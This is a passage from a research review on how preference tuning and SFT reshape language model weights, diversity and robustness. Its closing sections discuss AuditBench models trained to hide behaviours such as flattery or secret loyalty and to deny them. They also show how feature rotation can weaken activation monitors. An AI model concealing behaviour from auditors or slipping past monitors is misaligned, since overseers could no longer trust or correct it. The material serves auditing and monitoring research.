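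The stable rank of the full weight matrices, as opposed to that of the updates, barely changed. It was typically between 109 and 184 in the base models that Qi and colleagues studied. SFT changed it by at most 3.2%, and the stages after SFT changed it by at most 0.05%. The effective rank of activations, a separate measure, rose during DPO in Tulu 3.1.

### Rescaling, remixing and routing

Qi and colleagues also asked which part of an update produces the change in behaviour. They collected 12 training chains, each consisting of a base model and checkpoints trained from it, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. To describe every update in the base model's own terms, they computed

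$$P=U_0^\top\,\Delta W\,V_0$$

where the columns of $U_0$ and $V_0$ are the base matrix's output and input directions. The update then splits into three parts:

- *Rescaling*, the diagonal of $P$, makes existing routes stronger or weaker.
- *Remixing*, the rest of $P$, connects existing inputs to different existing outputs.
- *Routing* is whatever $P$ can't express, because it reads or writes directions that the base matrix ignored.

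Suppose a layer sends $v_1$ to $u_1$ with strength 3 and $v_2$ to $u_2$ with strength 1. Raising the 3 to 3.1 is rescaling. Also sending $v_1$ to $u_2$ with strength 0.2 is remixing, and sending it to a direction $u_3$ that the layer did not previously use is routing.

Four chains have a separate DPO or PPO stage after SFT. The table gives the size of each update relative to the weights it changed, $\|\Delta W\|_F/\|W\|_F$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

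| Starting model | SFT | Stage after SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.6% | 0.03% (DPO) |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.9% | 0.10% (PPO) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.3% | 0.20% (DPO) |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | 3.8% | 0.70% (DPO) |

The later stage changed the weights between 5 and 37 times less than SFT did. Mukherjee and colleagues also use Zephyr as their example of a dense DPO update, which left only about 7% of the weights unchanged. They attribute this to the lack of SFT before DPO, but Qi and colleagues list an SFT checkpoint between Mistral and Zephyr. If Mukherjee and colleagues compared Zephyr with the base model, their figure includes the SFT update.

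Singular values hardly changed in any chain. Qi and colleagues compared each matrix's singular values before and after training, and the cosine similarity was always above 0.9999. This was almost inevitable for the preference stages, because an update of 0.2% can't bring the similarity below about 0.999998. The result is more informative for the largest SFT update, at 29%, which could have lowered the similarity to about 0.96 but left it at 0.99993. Cosine similarity also doesn't detect changes that multiply all the singular values by the same number.

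Qi and colleagues then rebuilt the tuned models with parts of the update missing and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. They focused on 25 training stages that had raised the average score by at least one point. In 24 of these stages, the model rebuilt without the rescaling part of the update scored within 4.3 points of the full model.

The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Removing the rescaling part lowered its score from 49.2% to 28.9%, below the base model's 31.3%. The model kept reconsidering its reasoning, writing "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46.

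The 24 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. In seven of the 25 stages, the whole gain was less than 4.3 points, so the starting checkpoint would have met the same standard. In most cases, the rescaling part also made up only about 1% or less of the update's squared size. Even a random update would have a small rescaling part, since only $r$ of the $r^2$ entries in an $r \times r$ matrix are on the diagonal.

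Qi and colleagues compared removing the rescaling part with removing a random part of the same size. Only two SFT stages had a large enough rescaling part for a useful comparison. In one, removing the rescaling part lowered performance by 4.3 points, while removing a random part lowered it by 15.2. In the other, DeepSeek-R1, removing the rescaling part lowered performance by 20.3 points and removing a random part lowered it by 5.0. The first result supports the claim that rescaling matters little, but the DeepSeek-R1 result contradicts it.

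There is better evidence that remixing and routing are enough for large gains. SFT raised Olmo 3 Think's average from 7.3% to 61.1%, and the model reached 62.0% without rescaling. The evidence for preference stages is weaker. DPO on mathematics raised a Qwen model's score from 43.5% to 49.7%, and the model scored 49.8% without rescaling, but DPO in OLMo 2 and PPO in Llama 3 each added less than three points. Zephyr isn't among the 25 because its score fell during DPO.

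Routing doesn't necessarily add a new mechanism, because a direction that one layer ignored may already be in use elsewhere in the network. The size of the routing part also depends mostly on the shape of the matrices. The routing part made up about 26% of the squared size of OLMo 2's update in each of SFT, DPO and RLVR.

One of Qi and colleagues' broader claims probably comes from using the wrong starting checkpoint. They found that SFT and GRPO changed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.98), and concluded that the choice of algorithm hardly matters when the data and computing budget match. They measured both updates from Qwen3-14B, but *The Path Not Taken* lists the starting point as Qwen3-14B-Base. Subtracting the wrong checkpoint would add the same large difference to both updates and make them look alike. The two papers also disagree about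 the starting point of the only other reinforcement learning update of similar size, about 8%.

### Why a small update can still remove a mechanism

Small updates make it less likely that preference training builds a new network or dismantles the old one wholesale. They are consistent with the finding that DPO kept nearly all of the main attention heads that handle conflicting passages. But the size of an update is a poor measure of its effect. In one of Qi and colleagues' chains, reinforcement learning changed the weights of Xiaomi's MiMo 7B base model by 0.2% and raised its mathematics score from 9.6% to 49.7%.

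In OLMo 2 7B, SFT moved the weights more than 30 times as far as DPO did. Yet in Yang, Li and Holtzman's measurements, DPO lowered the branching factor, a measure of output variety, about half as much as SFT did.

Small weight changes can have large effects because a neuron adds up thousands of them. Suppose a simplified neuron multiplies 4,096 inputs by its weights and fires only if the total is above zero. Each input is 1 or −1, and each weight is about 0.02 in size. If training moves a quarter of the weights by one bfloat16 step, always in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by $1{,}024\times0.000122$, or about 0.125. The neuron's weights have changed by only 0.3% by the measure in the table above, but it no longer fires if its total was previously between 0 and 0.125.

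A neuron can also stop activating with almost no change to its own weights if its inputs shift, as happened to GPT-2's toxic neurons during DPO. A circuit can likewise stop contributing without any change to its weights if an earlier layer no longer activates it.

A dormant circuit of this kind differs from a deleted one because the right input could still activate it. Comparing weights can't establish whether that happens in practice. Testing it requires an intervention, such as restoring the base model's weights in whole layers of the tuned model and checking whether the missing answers return.

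## Interventions: restoring variety and inducing narrowness

Researchers test whether a circuit that has stopped contributing is dormant or gone by making a small change to a tuned model and checking whether the missing answers return. They can also test how small a change is enough to narrow a base model.

If preference tuning keeps a model's mechanisms and only changes which ones it uses, then a new prompt, a few supplied words or a few training steps should restore variety, and narrowing a base model should be just as easy. If tuning removes mechanisms, restoring variety should require the old weights or training data that reteaches the lost answers.

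If a prompt restores variety without containing the answers, that is strong evidence for selection, because the prompt adds nothing to the network. If a prompt fails to restore variety, that is only weak evidence against selection, because a different prompt might have worked. Narrowing a base model shows that the narrow answers were available before tuning, but not that the alternatives survived tuning.

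### Information that survives but goes unused

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that measured effective rank in Tulu 3.1, ran a controlled version of this test on small networks, where they could calculate in advance what each network should learn. The networks read streams of symbols generated by two hidden variables. One determined which class of answers was correct, and the other affected only which correct answer the pretrained network favored, much as details of a prompt influence which good story opening a base model writes. Post-training rewarded the networks only for giving an answer in the correct class.

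They then tested whether a linear probe could still read the second variable from the activations and whether the answers still depended on it, and measured how much of the activations' variance it accounted for. To test dependence, they swapped inputs that differed only in symbols related to the second variable and checked whether the answers changed. Information is *erased* if the probe fails, *rerouted* if the probe works but the answers no longer change, and *rescaled* if only the share of variance falls.

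After SFT, a probe could read the part of the information that helps predict the next symbol 98% as well as before, but the network's answers depended on the second variable only 15% as much. The network still used the information when predicting ordinary symbols. Its answers changed because the example answers used for SFT were chosen from the correct ones without regard to the second variable. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty ($\beta=1$) earned the same reward as SFT and kept the full dependence. DPO at $\beta=0.04$ also kept the pretrained network's relative preferences among correct answers almost exactly. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning usually settled on one answer per class regardless of the input, though the probe could still read most of the information.

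The variable's share of the variance fell in nearly all of these runs, in some by a factor of a thousand, whether or not the answers still depended on the variable. Training erased information only when Li and colleagues added strong weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero, and trained ten times as long. Even then, it erased only information that neither the reward nor next-symbol prediction required.

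Rerouting complicates the test because if tuning cuts the link between a surviving piece of information and the answer, prompts may be unable to restore variety even though a small change to the weights could. The networks also had only four layers, and their reward was exactly neutral among correct answers, whereas human raters tend to prefer typical ones. Still, Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in open language models. When they rewarded only the class of an answer, the models' preferences within a class moved away from the base model's without the KL penalty and returned to them with it.

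### Putting old layers back

One way to restore variety is to replace one unbroken block of layers in a finished chat model with the same layers from its base model, without any further training. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) call this Selective Layer Restoration in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*.

To choose the block, they use a task in which quality and variety are both easy to measure. The model has to give a random digit or letter from a stated range, such as 0 to 5, and nothing else. The answer is a single token, so its whole distribution can be read off without sampling. Quality is the total probability of the allowed answers:

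$$Q=\sum_{v\in V}p(v)$$

Variety is the entropy over the allowed answers $V$ after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Zhang and colleagues tried every possible block on 40 such prompts, then picked the block with the most variety among those that kept at least 90% of the tuned model's quality.

| Model | Layers restored (counting from 0) | Share of the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12–17 | 6 of 32 |
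| Qwen2.5 7B | 12–27 | 16 of 28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–27 | 11 of 42 |

Restoration with the same blocks also increased diversity on other tasks. For poems, stories and jokes, it raised the embedding distance between answers by 42.5% on average and lowered a judge's quality scores by 2.1%. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a national park, the entropy over correct answers rose by 112.7% and the share of possible answers that appeared at least once rose by 169.5%, while the proportion of correct responses fell by 1.8%.

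Zhang and colleagues tested the restored models only on GSM8K math problems that the tuned model had got wrong when always choosing its most likely token. The restored models solved more of these problems than the tuned models at every number of attempts from 1 to 64. But another model with the same overall accuracy as the tuned model would probably also do better on these problems, because it makes different mistakes.

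Averaging the base and tuned weights across the whole network gave smaller gains on all three kinds of task. For creative writing, it raised variety by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. In Llama, the average was 85% base weights, yet it usually gave less variety than restoring six layers completely. The effect therefore depends on where the weights are restored as well as how much. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network changed little, and restoring them at the end was less effective or reduced accuracy.

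Qwen's 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27, so the chosen block is the last 16 layers, and the control that restores the last 16 should be the same model. But Zhang and colleagues report a large drop in precision only for the control. At least one of the two must differ from its description, so the evidence for a special location is better in Llama and Gemma.

At a temperature of 1.5, restoration still gave more variety than the tuned model had without restoration. If tuning had only multiplied the final logits by a constant, raising the temperature would have been enough to undo that change.

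Restoration puts base weights back, so none of this shows that the tuned weights kept the mechanisms for varied answers. Restoring layers 12 to 17 of Llama would bring back a circuit in those layers whether tuning had deleted it or only weakened it. The experiment shows where the change matters and that the other 26 layers can still work with the base versions of these six. It also compares base models with finished chat models, so the change could come from any stage of tuning. Swapping layers between an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it would isolate the preference stage.

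Averaging the last checkpoint with an early one can also reverse the fall in pass@k during SFT on reasoning tasks. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025), this recovered pass@k almost completely and improved pass@1.

They explain the fall in pass@k by how success is spread over problems. Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 50%. If one solves every problem half the time, its pass@10 is 99.9%, but if the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 50%. Raising the temperature can even out the success rates but somewhat lowers average accuracy, whereas averaging the weights evened out the success rates and raised average accuracy. As with layer restoration, the early checkpoint may have supplied something that the late one had lost.

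### Narrowing a base model with a few words

Yang and colleagues made a base model's output less varied without changing its weights. They let the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model write answers, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word instead. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor (the effective number of choices for the next token) then dropped. The small model is less capable, so it probably contributed a style of answering rather than better knowledge.

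However, the words were inserted where the base model was undecided, and committing to any reasonable word there might have narrowed what followed. Inserting the base model's own most likely word at the same points would show how much of the narrowing depends on using a tuned model's words.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, narrowed the outputs of base models by changing only the prompt. They asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, and counted how often each image appeared in 100 samples. With a plain prompt, the Llama 3.1 8B base model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Two other base models, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, compared time to a thief 85% and 76% of the time. The other topics narrowed less, and Llama's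 most common image for language, a bridge, appeared in only 21% of samples.

Changing the examples in the prompt could also change the models' answers. Familiar metaphors made them more uniform, unusual metaphors made them somewhat less uniform, and examples drawn from nature led to images such as mist and seeds. A base model therefore has several narrow distributions, and the prompt influences which one it uses.

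To test whether SFT creates such preferences, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that used none of the five topics or their usual images. The model still developed a favorite image for four of the five topics, which it can't have copied from the metaphors. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. The added image rose to 48–92% of answers if it was already the model's favorite, but reached only 1–12% if it was the sixth most common. The model did not adopt deliberately odd images from food, such as time as a sandwich.

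Fortier and colleagues' own follow-up shows that SFT can introduce convergence, contrary to their conclusion that it can only reveal and amplify it. The model learned the odd metaphor from five to seven copies, less than 1% of the training examples. Strengthening an existing preference was still easier than creating one. The most common image also changed for some topics between Llama's base model, their SFT version and Meta's finished Instruct model, so a base model's most common answer doesn't reliably predict the final one.

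Their measurements of finished training pipelines are more informative about the preference stage. They sampled Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 checkpoints 50 times on each of 100 open-ended prompts. Answers were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more so. The ranking of prompts by how similar their answers were also changed little from one stage to the next, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99, so DPO mostly strengthened an existing pattern.

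### One distribution out of many

Tasks that ask for a random choice make it possible to follow this pattern answer by answer. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied 15 such tasks, including rolling a die and picking a prime number below 50, in OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B. They started each model's reply in 100 ways, from a formal announcement to a drum roll, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each.

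In the base models, the opening mattered a great deal. One might lead mostly to 7 and another mostly to 1. After SFT, nearly all 100 openings led to the same distribution. Samanta and colleagues compare this to crystallization, in which a liquid solidifies around a small seed crystal. Their seed is the base-model distribution closest on average to those of the SFT model:

$$x_{\text{seed}}=\arg\min_{x\in X_{\text{base}}}\frac{1}{|X_{\text{SFT}}|}\sum_{x'\in X_{\text{SFT}}}\text{MSE}(x,x')$$

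Each $x$ is a list of the probabilities of all valid answers for one opening, and MSE is the average squared difference between two such lists. The SFT distributions were much closer to the seed than the base model's most distant distributions were.

DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage then moved probability toward the seed's most common answers. Samanta and colleagues took the smallest set of answers that makes up 90% of the seed's probability and measured how much probability later checkpoints gave to that set. By the end of training, that probability was 1.43 times the base model's average in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3. It fell only when the task was picking a number from 1 to 500, and Samanta and colleagues suggest that their metrics work poorly for large sets of answers.

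We would expect this if SFT selects a distribution and preference tuning sharpens it. But Samanta and colleagues chose the seed as the best match out of 100 after seeing the SFT model's answers, so some resemblance is inevitable. Predicting the seed before SFT would be a much stronger test, which they leave for future work. They also found that a seed from one family's base model matched the other family's SFT model, which suggests that different models learn similar habits from similar text.

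The same experiment also provides evidence against pure selection. The 100 openings that produced many different distributions in the base model produced only one after SFT, so if the other distributions survived, these openings could no longer elicit them.

### When prompts no longer restore variety

Some prompts restore variety in tuned models. In the study of typicality bias, asking for several answers with their probabilities recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply in both base and tuned models, then fell again as the models continued. This shows that the low branching factor isn't fixed, but the rise may reflect uncertainty about how to continue nonsense rather than a wider range of good answers.

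Switching off a tuned model's written reasoning was less successful. Karouzos and colleagues report that it did not restore variety in Olmo 3 Think, although embedding distance increased slightly on two tasks. It recovered 0.025 of the 0.153 lost on IFEval and rose by 0.046 in stories. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 points on geometry problems. In mathematics, much of the remaining variation seemed to come from different wrong answers.

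Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is in the weights and not in the format of the answer. That is reasonable for most of their tasks, but a loss in the weights could still mean that the mechanisms remain and the model strongly favors some of them. Think had also learned to reason before answering, so an empty reasoning block was an unfamiliar input. Failure under those conditions is weak evidence that mechanisms were removed.

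Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, provide the strongest evidence that tuning can make alternatives harder to reach. They trained separate copies of a model toward each side of six cultural values, such as individualism or collectivism, using everyday dilemmas with one reasonable answer for each side. They then tested each copy on new questions. The study applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO to GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

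As expected, the models came to favor the side they had been trained on. They also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt described it and told them to follow it. This happened with all three training methods and on topics absent from training. In DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made the decline larger. The DPO and RLHF results isolate the effect of the preference objective, but the labels were far more one-sided than they would be in a real assistant's training.

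If tuning had changed only the model's default answer, a clear instruction should still have worked. To find out why it didn't, Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which of the two answers matched the described side. Models that could no longer follow the other side usually failed this test too. Dierking and colleagues call this a "can't" failure, as opposed to a "won't" failure, in which the model recognizes the right answer but doesn't give it.

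"Can't" is too strong a word, given how the questions are scored. A question counts as recognized only if the model picks the matching answer for both sides. A model that picks the same answer whichever side the prompt describes scores zero, even if the two sides can still be told apart perfectly from its activations. The distinction could be rerouted rather than erased, in Li and colleagues' terms, and we could find out only by measuring inside the network. Some models that no longer chose the other side's answer could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened that ability too.

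A repair experiment also suggests that most of the models' understanding of six cultural values survived SFT. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models whose recognition and steerability had fallen close to zero after SFT and trained them briefly on correctly answered recognition questions. After a small number of updates, both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their default side. Steerability recovered even though the repair data contained no instructions to take a side. So little training probably could not have rebuilt the models' understanding of these values.

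But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks. Dierking and colleagues describe this repair only for SFT, so it is unclear whether losses from DPO or RLHF are as easy to reverse. At least for SFT, the results fit neither pure selection nor complete removal, because a little new training was enough to reach the other side when an instruction in the prompt was not.

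### Preference tuning that increases variety

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that the ordinary DPO loss can increase variety with the right training pairs, so the loss itself does not destroy variety. Their method, DivPO, samples many answers from the model and scores them for quality. In each training pair, the preferred answer is the most unusual of the good ones, and the rejected answer is the most typical of the poor ones.

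Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) was tested on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by asking for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before further training, the model gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Ordinary DPO, trained to prefer correctly formatted answers over badly formatted ones, reduced variety further, even though its training pairs weren't chosen to favor any name, city or job. DivPO raised variety by up to 30% over the starting model and up to 45.6% over DPO on freshly sampled answers. In a second task, choosing keywords for a story, it raised variety by 74.6%.

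All the answers in DivPO's training pairs came from the tuned model, so training made that model's rarer answers more common without adding anything from the base model. This result supports the selection explanation. But both tasks were narrow, and producing a varied list of names requires far fewer mechanisms than producing a varied set of arguments or stories.

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, tried to restore variety on a much wider range of prompts. Their method, ReDiPO, collects 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, keeping their subject. After removing unsafe and low-quality answers, Samuel and colleagues pair answers with similar quality scores and prefer the one that is less like anything else in the set:

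$$D(r_i)=1-\max_{j\neq i}\ \text{sim}(r_i,r_j)$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two answers' embeddings. An answer scores high only if its nearest neighbor is quite different from it. The tuned model then trains on these pairs with standard DPO.

The table shows how many different answers each model gave in ten attempts on NoveltyBench, a set of 100 prompts with many acceptable answers. All three kinds of preference tuning started from the instruction-tuned model.

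| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Quality-based DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO raised variety by 134%, 33% and 44%, closing between 55% and 72% of the gap to the base model. Prompting the tuned models for varied answers helped much less. Performance losses were mostly small, though Llama's IFEval score fell from 74% to 68%. These runs used LoRA, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

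In Llama, the same loss lowered the number of different answers to 3.67 with one set of pairs and raised it to 7.42 with another, so the claim that DPO reduces diversity is incomplete without a description of the preference data. When Samuel and colleagues kept the filtered answers but paired them at random in a test with Olmo 3, nearly all of the gain disappeared (5.76, compared with 7.43). The extra variety came from consistently preferring the more unusual answer, not from exposure to a wider set of answers.

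SFT data can have a similar effect. Karouzos and colleagues found that the second round of SFT in Olmo 3 Instruct restored a median of 40% of the variety lost in the first.

ReDiPO is weaker evidence about what survives inside a tuned model, because about half of the original answers came from the base model. Training might have reactivated dormant mechanisms or taught the lost answers again. Olmo 3 still scored 6.64 without the rewriting step, but none of Samuel and colleagues' four component tests removed all of the base model's answers.

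DivPO's failure on these broader prompts might mean that the tuned models' own samples no longer contained enough variety to learn from. But DivPO also builds its pairs differently from ReDiPO. It contrasts good answers with poor ones and treats improbable answers as unusual, whereas ReDiPO pairs answers of roughly equal quality and compares their meanings. Running ReDiPO on the tuned model's samples alone would separate these explanations. If variety rose just as much, the base model's answers would be unnecessary, and the tuned weights must have kept most of what was needed to produce varied answers.

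## Consequences for robustness and oversight

If ordinary prompts no longer activate a mechanism that remains in the weights, it gives little protection when the mechanism in use fails. A tuned model could therefore be more fragile than its base model even if tuning removed no mechanisms.

Suppose any one of $n$ mechanisms can produce a behavior alone, and an unusual input disables each with probability $q$. If the failures are independent, the behavior fails with probability $q^n$. At $q=0.1$, the failure probability is 0.1% with three mechanisms and 10% with one.

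It is optimistic to assume that backup circuits fail independently, because they share components and one unusual input may disable several of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also found that some circuits work in isolation but can't take over in the full model. None of the circuit studies counted working backups before and after preference tuning, so the claim that tuning reduces their number is an inference. Sampling many answers is another kind of backup, and RLVR weakened it in Tulu 3.1, lowering pass@256.

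### Losing half an answer to a comma

The fragility of tuned models' answers is easier to measure. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 questions that call for long explanations, with and without a small constraint such as "Do not use any commas." A judge model compared the two answers and scored how thoroughly each covered the topic.

All seven instruction-tuned models gave less thorough answers under the constraints, with average losses of 17–48% as judged by GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B lost more than Llama 3.1 8B (35% against 26%), so scale didn't help. In blind ratings of three of the models, ten human evaluators found similar losses. Banning the word "the" caused about as large a loss as banning several punctuation marks, so the problem isn't limited to formatting.

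The base versions of three of these models lost much less on average. The third and fifth columns show how often the judge preferred the unconstrained answer.

| Model | Base, change in score | Base, unconstrained preferred | Tuned, change in score | Tuned, unconstrained preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | −11% | 59% | −17% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | 55% | −26% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +7% | 45% | −48% | 100% |

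Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning creates the fragility. Their evidence is convincing for Qwen but less so for the other models. When the constraint was to avoid "the", the Llama base model lost 23% and its tuned version 24%, while the Mistral base model lost 24% and its tuned version 20%. A base model could also lose less because it follows the instruction less closely. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from preference fine-tuning.

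The tuned models could still produce most of the missing text. When they answered freely first and then rewrote the answer to fit the constraint, Llama's answers kept 96% of their original length, compared with 49% when the constraint applied from the start. The figure rose from 52% to 91% for Mistral and from 13% to 59% for Qwen. This supports the view that tuning changed which responses the models select rather than removing their ability to produce others. However, part of the recovery may come from the rewriting prompt, which included an explicit instruction to stay comprehensive.

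The researchers trained linear probes on activations at the last prompt token to find out when a model settles on a short answer. In five tuned models, the probes explained 51–94% of the variance in answer length before the model had written anything. In base models, the probes did worse than always guessing the average length.

The researchers interpret this as a plan for the answer that instruction tuning introduces. A simpler explanation, that the probes detect only whether a prompt has a constraint, would produce similar numbers. Two-thirds of the prompts had a constraint and a third had none, so such a probe could predict length well in any model that gives much shorter answers under the constraint. Suppose free answers average 500 words and constrained ones 65, with a standard deviation of 80 words within each group. Whether a prompt has the constraint then explains 87% of the variance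 in length. If constrained answers average 250 words, it explains 68%. This would explain why the probes worked best in the models with the largest losses. It would also explain why they failed in base models, if the constraint has little effect on the length of those models' answers. The probes therefore show that a tuned model's response to the constraint is predictable, but not that that response depends on fewer mechanisms.

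The opening of an answer seems to strongly affect the rest of it. An instruction to skip opening phrases such as "Certainly!" cut Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113 and their thoroughness by 40%. Tuning narrows the range of likely tokens most at the start of an answer, so a model may depend on a familiar opening to reach its usual long format. But people also use "no preamble" to ask for a short reply, so Qwen's answers may have been shorter for that reason instead.

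Losses like these are easy to overlook in ordinary testing. The judge detected an average drop of 3.5% when it scored each of Llama 3.1 8B's answers separately, but a 23% drop when it was given both answers together.

### One refusal direction or many features

Developers add refusal mostly in post-training. If every refusal depended on a single direction in the activations, that direction would be a single point of failure.

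In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of questions whose answers the model can't know with refusals of unsafe requests. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on matched topics, with one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable version of each. In six models, the directions that separated refused prompts from answerable ones, one for each kind of refusal, had a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

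They also split each direction into a shared part and a specific part, and found that the shared part had a length of 0.92–0.95 out of 1. This adds nothing to the cosine. For two directions with cosine similarity $c$, the shared part always has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

which is 0.71 even when the directions are perpendicular. A better sign of how far the two refusals differ comes from classifiers. One trained on safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals only 58–63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The differences between the two kinds appeared mainly in later layers.

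Refusals look more varied when the categories are broader. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, ambiguous questions and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Son and colleagues had matched topics, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap between the two studies. With sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features common to many refusals and a larger set specific to particular subjects or styles. The crosscoder study had similarly found separate features for different kinds of harmful request.

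Intervention experiments in that study and in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) suggest that one direction largely controls safety refusals, but that refusals for other reasons depend on more than one.

These results are compatible if many features detect reasons to refuse and most of them feed into a narrow common signal. Refusal would then have few backups for that signal, so counting features would overstate how robust it is. Counting only directions would miss much of the variety in the computation behind refusal. This is an inference, because no experiment traced the features into the common direction.

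It is also unclear whether preference fine-tuning made refusal narrower. Base models don't refuse reliably, so there is no earlier set of refusal mechanisms to compare with. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal directions differed between base and post-trained models, while the directions for true and false statements were very similar. In Llama 3.1 8B, the places where the network stores facts also hardly moved. Maps of them in the base model had correlations of at least 0.98 with maps in both an SFT-only checkpoint and Meta's finished model. Post-training seems to have built or rearranged refusal mechanisms and left older mechanisms in place, rather than reducing many mechanisms to one.

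### Auditing a model by what changed

A model that changes little in tuning could be easier to audit, because an auditor could examine only its differences from the base model instead of the whole network. In Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK crosscoder narrowed the search to 134 chat-only latents, which one person could read through in a day or two.

Whether comparing a model before and after fine-tuning reveals what changed depends on how the change is distributed, and even a small change can be spread widely. When DPO made models less toxic, it changed all the MLP neurons slightly, so a list of the most changed neurons would have missed most of the effect. Comparisons can also raise false alarms, as they did for the control model in the sleeper-agent study.

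*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the best large test of auditing tools, didn't include this kind of comparison. It trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. It taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to admit to it, using either SFT or the preference method KTO. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was hidden.

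With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by sampling the model's continuations of many varied texts outside the chat format, without reading activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but made almost no difference on models that had learned the behavior from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models.

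These results count against activation tools only as this agent used them. They don't test model comparison, because none of the 13 configurations gave the agent the original Llama model's activations as a baseline. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use evidence from its tools. They also cite work by Minder and others in which simple interpretability methods recovered the fine-tuning data of some models trained on synthetic documents. That is encouraging for audits of narrow training, but it may not extend to a full preference stage, which changes many behaviors at once.

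AuditBench directly measures one case of a preference objective making oversight harder. Models trained against confession with KTO admitted to their hidden behavior less often than models trained with SFT, probably because SFT only rewards responses that don't confess, while KTO also penalizes those that do. The training data was designed to produce concealment, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary preference tuning causes it.

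### When a monitor's signal moves

Reliance on fewer mechanisms helps an auditor but is a risk for an automatic monitor. Suppose a monitor projects activations onto one direction and raises an alarm above a threshold that 1% of harmless cases exceed. If harmful cases average four standard deviations above harmless ones, the monitor catches about 95% of them. Now suppose that tuning rotates the underlying feature by 60 degrees but the model still represents the harm as strongly as before, and nothing else changes. The projection halves, so the gap shrinks to two standard deviations and the monitor catches 37% of harmful cases.

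Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested how well such tools carry over to other models. One tool was a direction that scores possible answers to a question by how correct they are, built from 50 labeled questions. Another was a probe for whether a film review is positive. To move a tool from one model to another, they ran the same unlabeled prompts through both and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then compared the carried tool with one built inside the second model:

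$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

Here $E$ is accuracy and $E_0$ is accuracy without the tool, so $R$ is 100% if the carried tool works as well as the native one.

The table shows the average $R$ for base models and their instruction-tuned versions. ARC is a science test, and TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions. The "general" map used only ordinary questions, and the other map also used unlabeled prompts like those the tool reads.

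| Direction of transfer | Tool | General map | With task prompts |
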